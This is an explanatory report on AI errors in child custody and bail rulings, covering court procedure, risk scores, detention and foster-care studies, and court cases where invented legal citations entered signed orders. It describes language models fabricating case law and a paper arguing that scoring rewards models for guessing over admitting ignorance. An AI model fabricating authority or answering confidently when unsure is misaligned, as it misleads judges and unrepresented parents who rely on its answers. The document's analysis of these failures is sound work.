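# Errors and Safeguards in the Use of AI for Child Custody and Bail Decisions

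## How courts decide custody and bail, and where AI enters

A custody ruling determines where a child lives and who makes the main decisions about the child's upbringing. A bail ruling determines whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges in both kinds of case work largely from documents written by parents and their lawyers, police officers, social workers and court staff. Some of those people now write with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), and some judges use it too. The systems involved fall into two very different groups. Generative AI, usually a large language model, writes text. A risk score applies a formula to a person's recorded history to estimate the chance of a defined event, such as a missed court date.

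### Custody

Most courts decide custody by the best interests of the child. The judge weighs several factors: who has looked after the child so far, how settled the child is at home and at school, what each parent can provide, whether there has been violence, and often what the child wants. Legislatures list the factors but rarely rank them, so the judge has wide discretion and the result depends heavily on which facts reach the courtroom. Most civil claims concern a past event, but a family court also has to look ahead, assessing the past to shape how people will behave towards each other afterwards (National Center for State Courts, 2018).

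Contested cases take months, so judges make temporary orders in the meantime. In England and Wales, the average case between private parties, usually the two parents, took 37 weeks in 2025, according to the government's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Rise in family court cases* reported that the average had fallen to 33 weeks by April to June 2026. A temporary order can therefore last most of a year, and the routine it creates may influence the final ruling because stability is one of the welfare factors. Final orders are often revisited. The National Center for State Courts estimated that about a quarter of new American family cases eventually reopen, and the reopened cases more often involved children and an active dispute.

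A protective order restricts one person's contact with another to prevent abuse. It is separate from custody, but a parent barred from approaching the family home will usually see the children less, or only under supervision. Judges commonly grant a short-term emergency order after hearing only the applicant, then hold a full hearing later. Applicants in England and Wales sought a record 36,376 domestic-violence orders in 2025.

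Child protection cases follow a separate process, in which a public agency asks the court to remove a child from home or supervise the family. The agency must prove abuse, neglect or a risk of serious harm before the court can make a lasting order about where the child should live. Much of its evidence consists of social workers' reports. The law in England and Wales sets a 26-week limit for these care proceedings, but in 2025 they took 38 weeks on average, and courts finished only 38% of them in time.

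Lawyers are common in child protection cases and much less common in disputes between parents. In England and Wales, about 84% of parties had a lawyer in public-law cases (those that an agency brings) with at least one hearing. Of the private-law cases that ended in 2025, neither side had a lawyer in 47% and both sides had one in 15%. New Law Journal's *Slight improvement in public family law resolution* (2026) put the share with no lawyers at 49% for the first quarter of 2026. In the United States, the National Center for State Courts examined 147,436 family cases from eleven large urban courts and found at least one party without a lawyer in 72%. Those cases closed in 2016 and 2017, and about half involved no minor children. Parties had lawyers more often when they contested the case, so the share is probably lower in contested custody cases. The lack of lawyers matters because an adversarial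 system relies on each side to find the other's mistakes.

### Bail

After an arrest, the accused appears before a judge or other judicial officer, usually within a day or two. The court must find probable cause, meaning that the known facts give reasonable grounds to believe the accused committed the offence. The United States Supreme Court has held that a judge must normally make this finding within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant. Judges often make it on the police's sworn statement alone.

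The court then decides whether to release the person, based on whether they are likely to come back for trial and, in most places, whether release would put anyone in danger. The mildest option is release on a promise to appear. The court can also add conditions, such as supervision, a tracking device or a ban on contacting the alleged victim. The judge may instead set cash bail, a sum that the person must deposit before leaving jail. Where the law allows, the judge may also order detention. People can therefore be held before trial because a judge ordered it or because nobody paid their bail.

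*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, took three to seven minutes per person. An official called a commissioner dealt with some 20 to 40 people in a session of 90 to 150 minutes. The prosecutor worked from a colleague's file, which held the charges, a sworn police affidavit and a short criminal history, and sometimes read it for the first time at the hearing. The defence lawyer had a one-page form on which an assistant or intern had noted the accused person's home, family and job that morning.

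Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was so burdensome that it went unused, so the commissioner in effect chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which required no money up front. Between 2012 and 2016, 72% of people arrested in the county received only signature bonds. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same county, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) note that this choice did not fully determine who was released, because some people paid the cash and some with signature bonds stayed in jail after immigration or other authorities asked for a hold.

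### From the author to the signature

A mother seeking temporary custody, or her lawyer, writes a motion that sets out the law and cites authority (a statute, rule or earlier decision on which the court may rely). The motion is accompanied by a sworn statement of facts. The other parent receives a copy and may answer. In many American courts, the mother's lawyer also supplies a proposed order, which is a draft ruling in the court's format with a line for the judge's signature. A judge who agrees with her may edit the draft or sign it unchanged. A sentence that a chatbot wrote for one parent can therefore become a finding of the court.

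Bail papers usually begin with a police officer's account. In Dane County, this account went into an affidavit, which prosecutors increasingly dictated to save time. The commissioner usually read the affidavit before the hearing and looked at it again on a screen when the clerk called the case. The prosecutor's speech drew on the same affidavit, so a mistake in it would have reached the commissioner through two sources that looked independent. Some people appeared before the prosecutor had settled on charges, and their hearings proceeded on the charges the police recommended. The county's risk score also used the current charge. Court staff called assessors prepared 15 to 30 scores a day by looking up each person's record in several databases and typing the results into a program.

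Judges may also use AI themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes how Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

| Entry point | Who produces it | Kind of claim | Who could check it before the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties' filings | Lawyers, or parents and accused people without one | Law and fact | The other side; the judge or a law clerk |
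| Proposed orders | Usually one party's lawyer | Law and fact, worded as the court's own conclusions | The other side, if it sees the draft; the judge before signing |
| Police and agency reports | Police officers, social workers | Fact, sometimes with a prediction of harm | The officer or social worker who was there; the person described; anyone with a recording |
| Risk scores | Court or pretrial staff who enter data into a formula | Prediction | Either lawyer, with the person's record and the scoring rules |
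| The judge's or clerk's own research and drafting | The judge, a law clerk or other court staff | Law, and summaries of fact | The judge and staff; the parties only if the judge shows them |

How to check a claim depends largely on what kind of claim it is. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a cited case in a few minutes. A false statement about what happened in a private home is much harder to catch, because only the people present or a recording can contradict it. On the day of the ruling, a lawyer can check the data and arithmetic behind a prediction about one person, but not whether the prediction will prove correct. Many of these checks also depend on an opponent with the time and skill to make them, and a large share of custody cases lack one. When a judge or clerk uses AI, even a well-prepared opponent may not see the output until the ruling is issued.

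### Writing text and computing scores

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for American judges, separates AI that classifies or predicts from generative AI, which produces new content in response to a prompt. The distinction can be confusing at first, because a language model generates text by predicting words.

A language model builds a passage out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

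p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Further training makes it more likely to give answers that people rate as helpful or that pass set tests.

No term in that product measures whether the text is true. The most likely words about a famous statute still tend to be correct, because people mostly write accurately about familiar matters. But the training text may contain only one decision on a narrow point of custody law, or none, alongside millions of legal citations on other subjects. If a draft reads "Courts give weight to a child's settled routine; see", the likely continuation is two surnames, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and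 a year. A model can supply all of these in perfect form for a case that no court ever decided. It learned the form from citations in general, so a well-formed citation is no evidence that the particular case exists.

Vendors of legal research tools make invented cases less likely by having the program search a database first and place the documents it finds in the prompt. But the model still generates its account of what a real case held one token at a time, and that account can be wrong. Similarly, a fluent summary of a hearing or an arrest may include a detail that nobody mentioned.

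The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial instrument, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to calculate risk scores for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. In Dane County, a local table, which Ben-Michael and colleagues describe as a deterministic formula, converted the scores into a recommendation. The same inputs always give the same result, and a lawyer who has the record and the published weights can check the calculation by hand. A language model instead composes text, which can differ each time it is given the same prompt and can't be checked by repeating a simple sum. Whether to call the PSA AI is partly a matter of taste. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the term for data-driven algorithms in general, while others would call the PSA a points table. Its errors also differ from a language model's. Someone may enter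 the wrong record, or a correctly calculated score may fit people with similar records on average but mislead about the defendant.

### How common each use is

The most careful survey of judges' own AI use covers the federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 502 judges from a population of 1,738 and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work (38.4% never had), but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, both for the judges (30.0%) and for others in their chambers (39.8%). About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted it, and roughly a quarter had no official policy.

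Linna believes this is the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Still, it supports only limited conclusions about bail, and even fewer about custody. With 112 responses, chance alone could move the headline figure by about nine percentage points either way, and judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more or less likely to reply. Federal courts do not handle ordinary custody disputes. Of the 112 respondents, 31 were bankruptcy judges, who decide neither custody nor bail, and only 32 were magistrate judges, who conduct most federal bail hearings.

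State courts decide nearly all American custody cases and most bail cases, but the evidence about their use of AI is weaker. The Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed 116 judges and other staff of state and local courts for *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026). About half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research, while the most common uses among all court professionals were drafting and editing. Most relied on public products such as ChatGPT. The federal judges tended to use tools built for legal work, so the courts that decide custody may be using software that draws on less legal material. One state judge who had lost a law clerk to budget cuts described using AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare the material with case law and statutes.

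A little over 10% of the respondents reported that their court had built AI into its operations. In the same survey series a year earlier, 17% of 443 respondents said their court used generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). The two questions differ, so the figures don't show whether use rose or fell. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* summarises interviews with 13 judges who adopted AI early. Several compared the software to an intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer. Judges who agree to an hour's interview about AI are probably more careful with it than most.

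There is no count of the filings that parties write with AI, only impressions. Almost two-thirds of respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute survey said they were seeing more AI-written filings from people without lawyers. However, court staff cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a document, and the figure does not separate family cases from others. Greiner and colleagues reported in 2020 that dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, had adopted the PSA risk score, but this does not show how many judges read the score before ruling. There is also no national count of the proposed orders, police reports or social-work reports that AI helped to write.

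## Why errors in these rulings do severe harm

Four properties determine how severe a wrong ruling is. Size is how much worse off the error leaves someone. Reversibility is how much of the loss a later correction can restore. Speed is how soon the harm occurs compared with how long an appeal takes. Preventability is whether the person harmed had a realistic chance to stop the error before the ruling. An error can be severe in one of these respects but not in another. For example, if a court divides a divorcing couple's savings incorrectly, one spouse may lose a large sum, but the other can pay it back.

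If a court wrongly bars a father from seeing his two-year-old for a year, by the end of that year he has missed a third of the child's life. A later order can restore contact but not the lost time, and it may not restore the old arrangement, because the child has settled into a routine without him. The harm starts on the day of the order, while an appeal usually takes months. His right to answer the allegations may not prevent this, because the judge may have made the first order after hearing only the mother, and many parents in his position have no lawyer for the later proceedings.

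A court that returns a child to an abusive parent risks the child's serious injury or death. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) cites government figures that attributed 1,400 American child deaths a year directly to abuse. An injury can happen within days, before anyone has drafted an appeal, and no court can undo it. The child also has the least chance of preventing the mistake, because adults write the filings and reports, and a young or frightened child may never tell the court what happens at home.

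Three weeks in jail is long enough for even an innocent person to lose a job or a home, and few appeals could finish in that time. A guilty plea is often the quickest way out, but it leaves a criminal record that outlasts the detention. About 467,500 people were awaiting trial in American local jails in mid-2014, up from 298,100 in 1996. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) reports that most people detained before trial appear to be there because they cannot afford bail, which is often a few thousand dollars or less.

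### What jail before trial does

People jailed before trial tend to face more serious charges than people who are released, so they would probably fare worse even without detention. To isolate the effect of detention, economists study courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges detain more readily than others, but the people assigned to strict and lenient judges should be alike in everything except their odds of detention. If the two groups later fare differently, detention is the most likely cause.

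Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang applied this method to more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention significantly raised the chance of a conviction, mostly through plea deals, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). It also did harm after the case ended. According to Dobbie and Yang's (2021) summary of the estimates, detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to hold a formal job and reduced what they received in unemployment insurance and the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Both benefits depend on formal work, so someone who loses a job because of detention may also lose some of this support.

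Stevenson (2016), in *Distortion of Justice*, used a finer version of the same idea. Bail magistrates who are strict about one offence are often lenient about another, so a person's chance of detention depends on the combination of magistrate and charge. The magistrate strictest on shoplifting was 30 percentage points more likely to detain someone accused of it than the most lenient one. Stevenson estimated that detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, against an average of 50%. Most of that rise, 5.3 points, came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have avoided conviction. Not all of them were innocent, since prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people. At that rate, detaining fifteen people whose release was in doubt produces about one extra conviction.

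The pressure to plead is probably strongest in misdemeanour cases. The likely sentence is short, so a detained person, guilty or not, can get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for trial. Heaton and colleagues studied over 380,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in Harris County, Texas, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Findings from Harris County* (2017). They compared detained and released people after adjusting for many differences between them, then checked the result against a natural experiment based on the timing of cases. In both analyses, detention appeared to cause worse outcomes, including more guilty pleas. The researchers also warned that earlier research had overstated the damage because it adjusted for too few differences.

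These studies found little sign that detention improves public safety. In Philadelphia and Miami, it had no net effect on future crime, possibly because jail prevents offences during the stay and causes about as many afterwards. Heaton and colleagues argued that the Harris County system might even make the public less safe. That claim could soon be tested, because the federal court's ruling in *ODonnell v. Harris County, Texas et al* (2017) led the county to release many more people accused of misdemeanours. In *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform*, Heaton (2022) treated the abrupt change as a natural experiment and found a 6% decrease in new prosecutions.

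The studies that rely on judge assignment measure effects only for people about whom judges would disagree. Their results apply fairly well to AI errors, since a false sentence in a police report is most likely to change the ruling in a close case. But a fabricated history of violence could move someone from certain release to certain detention, and the results apply less well there. The estimates also average over stays of different lengths, so they do not isolate the effect of a three-week stay.

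### What removing a child does

Doyle used the same approach to study child protection in Illinois. A local team there typically has about eight investigators, who take new reports of abuse or neglect in rotation, so chance largely decides whether a family meets a strict one or a lenient one. The investigator collects the evidence and makes a recommendation, and a judge has the final say. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

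effect of removal = (average outcome under strict investigators − average outcome under lenient ones) ÷ (share removed under strict investigators − share removed under lenient ones)

The division is needed because most children would have had the same placement under a strict or a lenient investigator. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of strictness raised the share of children who entered foster care only from 25% to 31%. Dividing by these six percentage points multiplies both the difference in outcomes and the random noise by about 17. The method also assumes that investigators affect children's futures only through removal, and that a strict investigator would remove every child whom a lenient one would.

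Of the 15,039 children in the Cook County sample, 17% later came before the juvenile court. Doyle estimated that removal raised this risk by 35 percentage points for children whose removal investigators might disagree about. The standard error was 14 points, so the plausible range is roughly 8 to 62. Removal also appeared to cut later earnings by $1,296 a quarter, more than the $1,044 that the average person in the sample earned. An effect that large is hard to take literally, and Doyle urged caution. He was more confident that removal was unlikely to bring these children large benefits. His follow-up paper, *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (2008), found that removal made such children two to three times more likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults.

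*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) repeated the design with more than 200,000 investigations in Michigan and found nearly the opposite. Foster care reduced later allegations of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 25.5%. It also raised school attendance by 6% and maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations, though the evidence for the maths gain was statistically weaker. *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) later found that removal in Michigan also substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

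| | Illinois (Doyle) | Michigan (Gross and Baron) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1990–2001 | 2008–2016 |
| Children studied | Aged about 5 to 15, in families already on public health insurance for the poor | Pupils at state-funded schools |
| Average time in foster care | About four years | 19 months |
| Foster children who lived in three or more homes | 45% (in 1998) | 31% |
| Juvenile delinquency after removal | Higher | Lower, but imprecisely measured |

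Gross and Baron think long, unstable placements in Illinois are the most likely reason for the difference. Foster care may also have improved nationally, because a 1997 federal law sought to shorten placements and agencies now place more children with relatives. Gross and Baron found little sign that the Michigan children came from more dangerous homes. Age may explain part of the difference, since Doyle found harmful effects on delinquency and teenage births among children aged 10 to 15, while the Michigan benefits were concentrated in children aged 10 and under. But Gross and Baron's evidence on whether the children's characteristics explain the difference was mixed. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the Michigan data rule out a rise in delinquency as large as Doyle's central estimate, although his margin of error was wide.

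The timing of the Michigan gains suggests that removal helped children through changes in their parents. Children did no better during their first year away. They improved later, after most had returned to their parents, who had meanwhile received services such as drug treatment, parenting classes and counselling. Those parents were also less likely to abuse or neglect a child in later years. The same services without removal had little measurable effect. The Michigan study therefore measures the effect of a temporary separation combined with pressure and help for the parent, while many Illinois children spent years moving between homes.

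Neither study shows what happens to a child whom a court removes from a safe home because of a false report. If the Michigan benefits came mainly because parents changed, a child whose parent never needed to change would suffer the separation and gain little from it. The separation could also happen quickly, since half of Michigan removals took place within about ten days of the start of the investigation.

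None of these studies covers disputes between parents, where causal evidence appears to be much scarcer. Their design is hard to apply to such disputes. Many parents settle, so those who reach a ruling are unusual. Custody orders can divide a child's time in many ways, so there is no single treatment to compare with its absence. Researchers would also need to follow the children for years. Doyle could do this only because Illinois had linked its child protection, court, health and earnings records. For the father who loses a year of contact, there is no measured effect, so the case that the harm is large rests on what contact means to a parent and a young child.

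### When detention costs less than release

A judge who decides on bail can make two opposite mistakes, and reducing one usually increases the other. Call a release wrongful if the person would go on to do what the court fears, and a detention wrongful if the person would have complied. Set the cost of a wrongful release at 1, and let c be the cost of a wrongful detention on the same scale. If p is the probability that this person, once released, would do the feared thing, then:

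expected cost of release = p

expected cost of detention = (1 − p) × c

Detention has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)c is less than p. Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(1 + c), and therefore:

p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrongful detention compared with a wrongful release | c | Risk above which detention costs less |
|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 1/3 | 25% |
| The same | 1 | 50% |
| Twice as much | 2 | 67% |

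The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harm that a threshold implies. A judge who detains everyone with a risk above 10% is acting as if a wrongful detention did only a ninth as much harm as a wrongful release, because 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9. That ratio might be defensible if the feared event is a killing, but it is much harder to defend if the event is a missed court date, because detention makes people more likely to lose their jobs and to plead guilty. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, counts both effects among the long-term harms of detention, along with lost access to the social safety net for several years after arrest.

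Courts are likely to set c too low, because they see mistaken releases more clearly than mistaken detentions. A released person who commits a violent offence may appear in the news, but nobody can observe whether someone in jail would have stayed out of trouble if released.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most realistic corrections raise the threshold. For example, it counts no harm from a correct detention, yet a person who really would have missed court can also lose a job while in jail. If detention does harm c whether or not it was needed, it is worthwhile only when p exceeds c. At c = 1/3 the threshold rises from 25% to 33%, and at c = 1 no risk is high enough.

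The formula also assumes that detention fully prevents the feared harm. If detention prevents only a fraction s of that harm, because some offences are only delayed, the threshold becomes c / (s + c). With c = 1/3 and s = 1/2, the threshold is 40%. The formula considers only detention and unconditional release. Supervision or a reminder before the hearing may reduce the risk with much less harm than jail, in which case unconditional release is the wrong alternative to compare with detention.

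Finally, the judge has to know p. A person's true risk might be 15%, but someone else's conviction in their file makes it look like 30%. With c at 1/3, this error leads a judge who applies the rule correctly to detain a person who should be released.

### Rights that limit the sum

Even with perfect numbers, the formula would justify jailing anyone whose risk passed the threshold, including people whom nobody had accused of a crime. Most people would reject that, which suggests that the loss of a person's liberty is more than one harm to be weighed against others.

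The United States Supreme Court took a middle position in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets federal judges detain some defendants before trial because they are dangerous. The majority accepted that public safety can outweigh an individual's liberty, but it called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception" and relied on the limits that Congress had written into the Act. The Act allowed detention for dangerousness only for serious categories of crime, and it gave the accused a right to a lawyer, a hearing and a prompt appeal. The government had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard of proof, that no release conditions would reasonably protect other people. Three justices dissented, including Thurgood Marshall, who argued that jailing people for crimes they might commit contradicts the presumption of innocence.

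The standard of proof in *Salerno* doesn't set how likely a defendant must be to commit another offence. A court could have overwhelming evidence that a defendant belongs to a group in which 20% commit another offence. It would then be sure of the 20% figure, but the offence would still be unlikely. Defendants who can't pay cash bail can also be jailed without any finding that they are dangerous.

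*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned how much proof a state needs to end a parent's legal rights permanently. New York required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence. Its reasoning is close to the cost threshold. A preponderance standard makes sense if the two possible errors are about equally bad (c = 1). The majority thought wrongly ending parental rights was worse, because it destroys a family for good, while wrongly refusing to end them usually leaves the child in an unsatisfactory situation that a court can revisit. If clear and convincing evidence meant 75% confidence, a number the Court did not set, the implied c would be 3.

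The majority also worried about the vague legal tests and the state's ability to assemble a much stronger case than most parents could. Both make errors more likely and harder for the parent to prevent. However, the protection in *Santosky* applies only to the permanent termination of parental rights. Courts commonly decide disputes between parents on a preponderance of the evidence, and a wrong order in such a dispute can still keep a parent and child apart for a year.

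### Why custody does not fit the model

The four dissenting justices in *Santosky* argued that a child's interest in a stable home could matter as much as a parent's interest in keeping the family together, so neither error was clearly worse. It is even harder to tell which error is worse in ordinary custody disputes.

Bail law starts from release, and the judge decides whether the risk justifies departing from it. A custody court has no equivalent starting point, because the child has to live somewhere. The judge has to compare the possible harms in each home, and both may be uncertain. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a father has been violent. In a bail case, the judge could compare that figure with a threshold. In a custody case, the judge also needs to know about the mother. If her drug use creates a 40% chance of serious neglect, the father's home might be safer, depending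 on how bad each harm would be.

Keeping the current arrangement also carries risk, since it may exist only because of a temporary order that the court made on incomplete evidence. Foster care is not a safe fallback, because the Illinois and Michigan studies disagree about whether removal helps or harms children in doubtful cases. The formula needs a value for c, but researchers cannot be confident here that an additional removal does net harm on average.

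Custody also has no single event that later proves the ruling right or wrong, whereas a person on bail either appears in court or does not. A child may become safer but lonelier, or do well at school while losing touch with a grandparent. The people affected can also have different interests. A year without contact may devastate a father even if his child copes well, and the best-interests standard directs the judge to the child's welfare. A false statement about one parent therefore changes a comparison that the judge makes mostly without numbers, rather than simply raising a measurable risk above a known threshold. This makes it hard to tell from the ruling how much the false statement mattered.

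## Invented legal authority

An invented authority is a case, statute or quotation that does not exist but that someone presents to a court as law. The simplest form is a case that no court decided. A citation may also pair a real case's name with a false year, volume and page, so that anyone who looks up the reference finds something else. Sometimes the case is real but does not contain the quoted sentence. Lawyers and judges call all of these hallucinations. They also use the word when someone cites a real source for a point it does not support, but that is a separate error, which occurred in the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026).

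### When a model invents a case

People look hardest for a precedent when the legal point is new or the law is against them, and in those situations none may exist. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a California decision holding that judges must weigh an owner's emotional stability when deciding who keeps a pet. The request already contains the court, the subject and the holding, so the model only has to add a case name and citation numbers. If no real decision fits, any citation it supplies will be false.

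The model could also reply that it knows of no such case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers discourage this answer by the way they train and grade models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. If the test instead deducted k points for a wrong answer, a guess would earn p − (1 − p)k points on average, and guessing would help only when p was above k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main existing tests are scored.

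The wording of a question can make a model more likely to invent legal authority, because models tend to accept what the user takes for granted. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi and European data protection law, therefore includes trap questions whose correct answer is that no provision exists. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without lawyers are especially exposed because they are more likely to state a popular misconception as if it were law, and the model may then build its answer on it. This is plausible but has not been measured.

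*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% of queries for commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering, and at least 58% for general-purpose models. The second figure comes from a 2024 test of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both figures include false statements about real law as well as invented cases, so neither is the chance that a user receives an invented case.

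Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that the share of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across successive GPT models. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of the 5,140 numbered citations produced by 15 models pointed to a provision that does not exist, though 45.2% pointed to the wrong one. That test probably understates the risk of invented case law, because a guessed article number usually matches a real article, while a guessed case name will rarely match the case printed at the guessed page.

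### Two false cases in a signed order

The California Court of Appeal's 5 March 2026 decision in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* shows in unusual detail how invented authority can get into a family court's order. The dispute was about a dog rather than a child. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion.

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in San Diego in 2022. Two years later, Torres Campos asked the family court for shared custody of Kyra, a Labrador that lived with Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free.

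Bonar first wrote to Torres's lawyer, refusing the request and citing two decisions. According to the letter, *Marriage of Twigg* (1984) made the emotional well-being and stability of the parties crucial in custody decisions, and *Marriage of Teegarden* (1995) stressed stability for dependants. No court decided *Twigg*, and the volume and page in the letter belong to a criminal case. *Teegarden* is real, but it dates from 1986, appears in a different volume and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus.

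Munoz repeated the *Twigg* citation in a sworn declaration to the court, adding that the precedent applied to pets. Torres disputed her statements in his reply but did not mention that the case was fictional. A commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, heard both testify on 19 September 2024. She refused Torres any visits and told his lawyer to write up the ruling. Trial courts quite often give a party this job, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* explains.

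The losing side's lawyer drafted the order and listed both false cases, which had come from the winning side, as authority for considering the parties' well-being and stability. The commissioner approved the draft as matching her oral ruling. It is not clear how *Teegarden* got into the draft. Bonar had used it in her letter, but the appeal court's account of Munoz's declaration mentions only *Twigg*. There was no transcript of the hearing, and Bonar later could not recall whether anyone had argued either case there.

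Torres appealed, but in August 2025 the appeal court dismissed his case because he had not filed an opening brief. He asked the judges to reinstate it, arguing that it raised a novel issue. Bonar answered that the issue was not novel and cited the two cases as proof. In a second request, about a year after the hearing, Torres's side pointed out for the first time that the cases did not exist.

Bonar called this accusation baseless. She gave an exact date for *Twigg* and two further references to it in other law reports, all of them false. When the court ordered her to supply a copy of the decision, she admitted there was none. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer, which a friend had sent her. Bonar said that because the citations were in the court's official record, she had assumed someone had already vetted them. She could not explain the date and extra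 references, but conceded that she might have got false information about both cases from AI tools. Nobody established which person or program first produced *Twigg*.

Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes a chain in which each person trusted the citation because the previous one had. Suppose four people handle a citation and each has a 50% chance of looking it up. If they decide independently, it goes unchecked one time in sixteen, compared with half the time if the last three rely on the first. Adding more readers does little good if each assumes the previous one checked.

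The appeal court held that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses their discretion. Discretion is the freedom to choose within the law, so a judge guided by fictional cases is not exercising it. The court did not say that the commissioner had reached the wrong result. She could lawfully have considered the same factors, but the fictional cases might have changed how much weight she gave them.

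Even so, the judges affirmed the order. Torres had forfeited the right to raise the argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order, submitted it without checking the citations and never objected. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined to, because that would have excused his lawyer's failure. It fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. Munoz kept the dog, according to the LA Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should*.

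The invented citation could have followed the same route in a dispute over a child instead of a dog. Parents also file declarations in family court, and their lawyers also draft orders. Appeal courts review child custody orders for abuse of discretion too, and the judges in the dog case took that standard from a child custody case. *Twigg* was supposed to be about custody in general, and Munoz extended it to pets, so a parent could have cited it unchanged. The invented rule would then have made the parents' emotional well-being crucial in a decision that is supposed to depend on the child's.

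Forfeiture would also be harder to accept in a child's case, because the child would suffer for a mistake by a parent's lawyer. The judges called the circumstances highly unusual, and they might well use their power to overlook a forfeiture if a child's home depended on it, but the decision doesn't settle whether they would.

### When the winning side wrote the draft

The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) involved a similar failure but had a different outcome. Sufyan Esaam obtained a divorce in July 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publication, a method courts allow when someone cannot be found. She later asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that she had moved to Texas and that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

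Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in her response to Shahid's request, and the order appeared to be her draft. The appeal court made no finding about how the cases got into the order and could only speculate about whether AI was involved. Shahid pointed out the problem on appeal, but Lynch's brief did not address it. Of the brief's 15 citations, 11 were either fictitious or irrelevant, and Lynch used one of those 11 to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees.

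The court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and imposed the largest penalty available, $2,500. Shahid had no transcript of the earlier hearing. This would normally have been a serious obstacle, because appeal judges presume that a trial court followed the law unless the record shows otherwise, but the false citations in the order were enough to rebut that presumption.

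Torres also lacked a transcript, and he lost a separate argument about the legal test for pet custody as a result. But he lost his complaint about the false cases because of who wrote the draft. The California judges even cited *Shahid* with approval for the point that fictional cases can prevent a meaningful appeal. A signed order based on invented law therefore seems more likely to survive if the person it harmed helped to write it, however serious the error.

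A criminal case in the same state had a similar result to Shahid's. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who keeps a public database of decisions about AI hallucinations, records that the Georgia Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* on 5 May 2026. He counted two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones, and says both the prosecutor and the judge used AI. The penalties included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court.

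### False citations that a court caught

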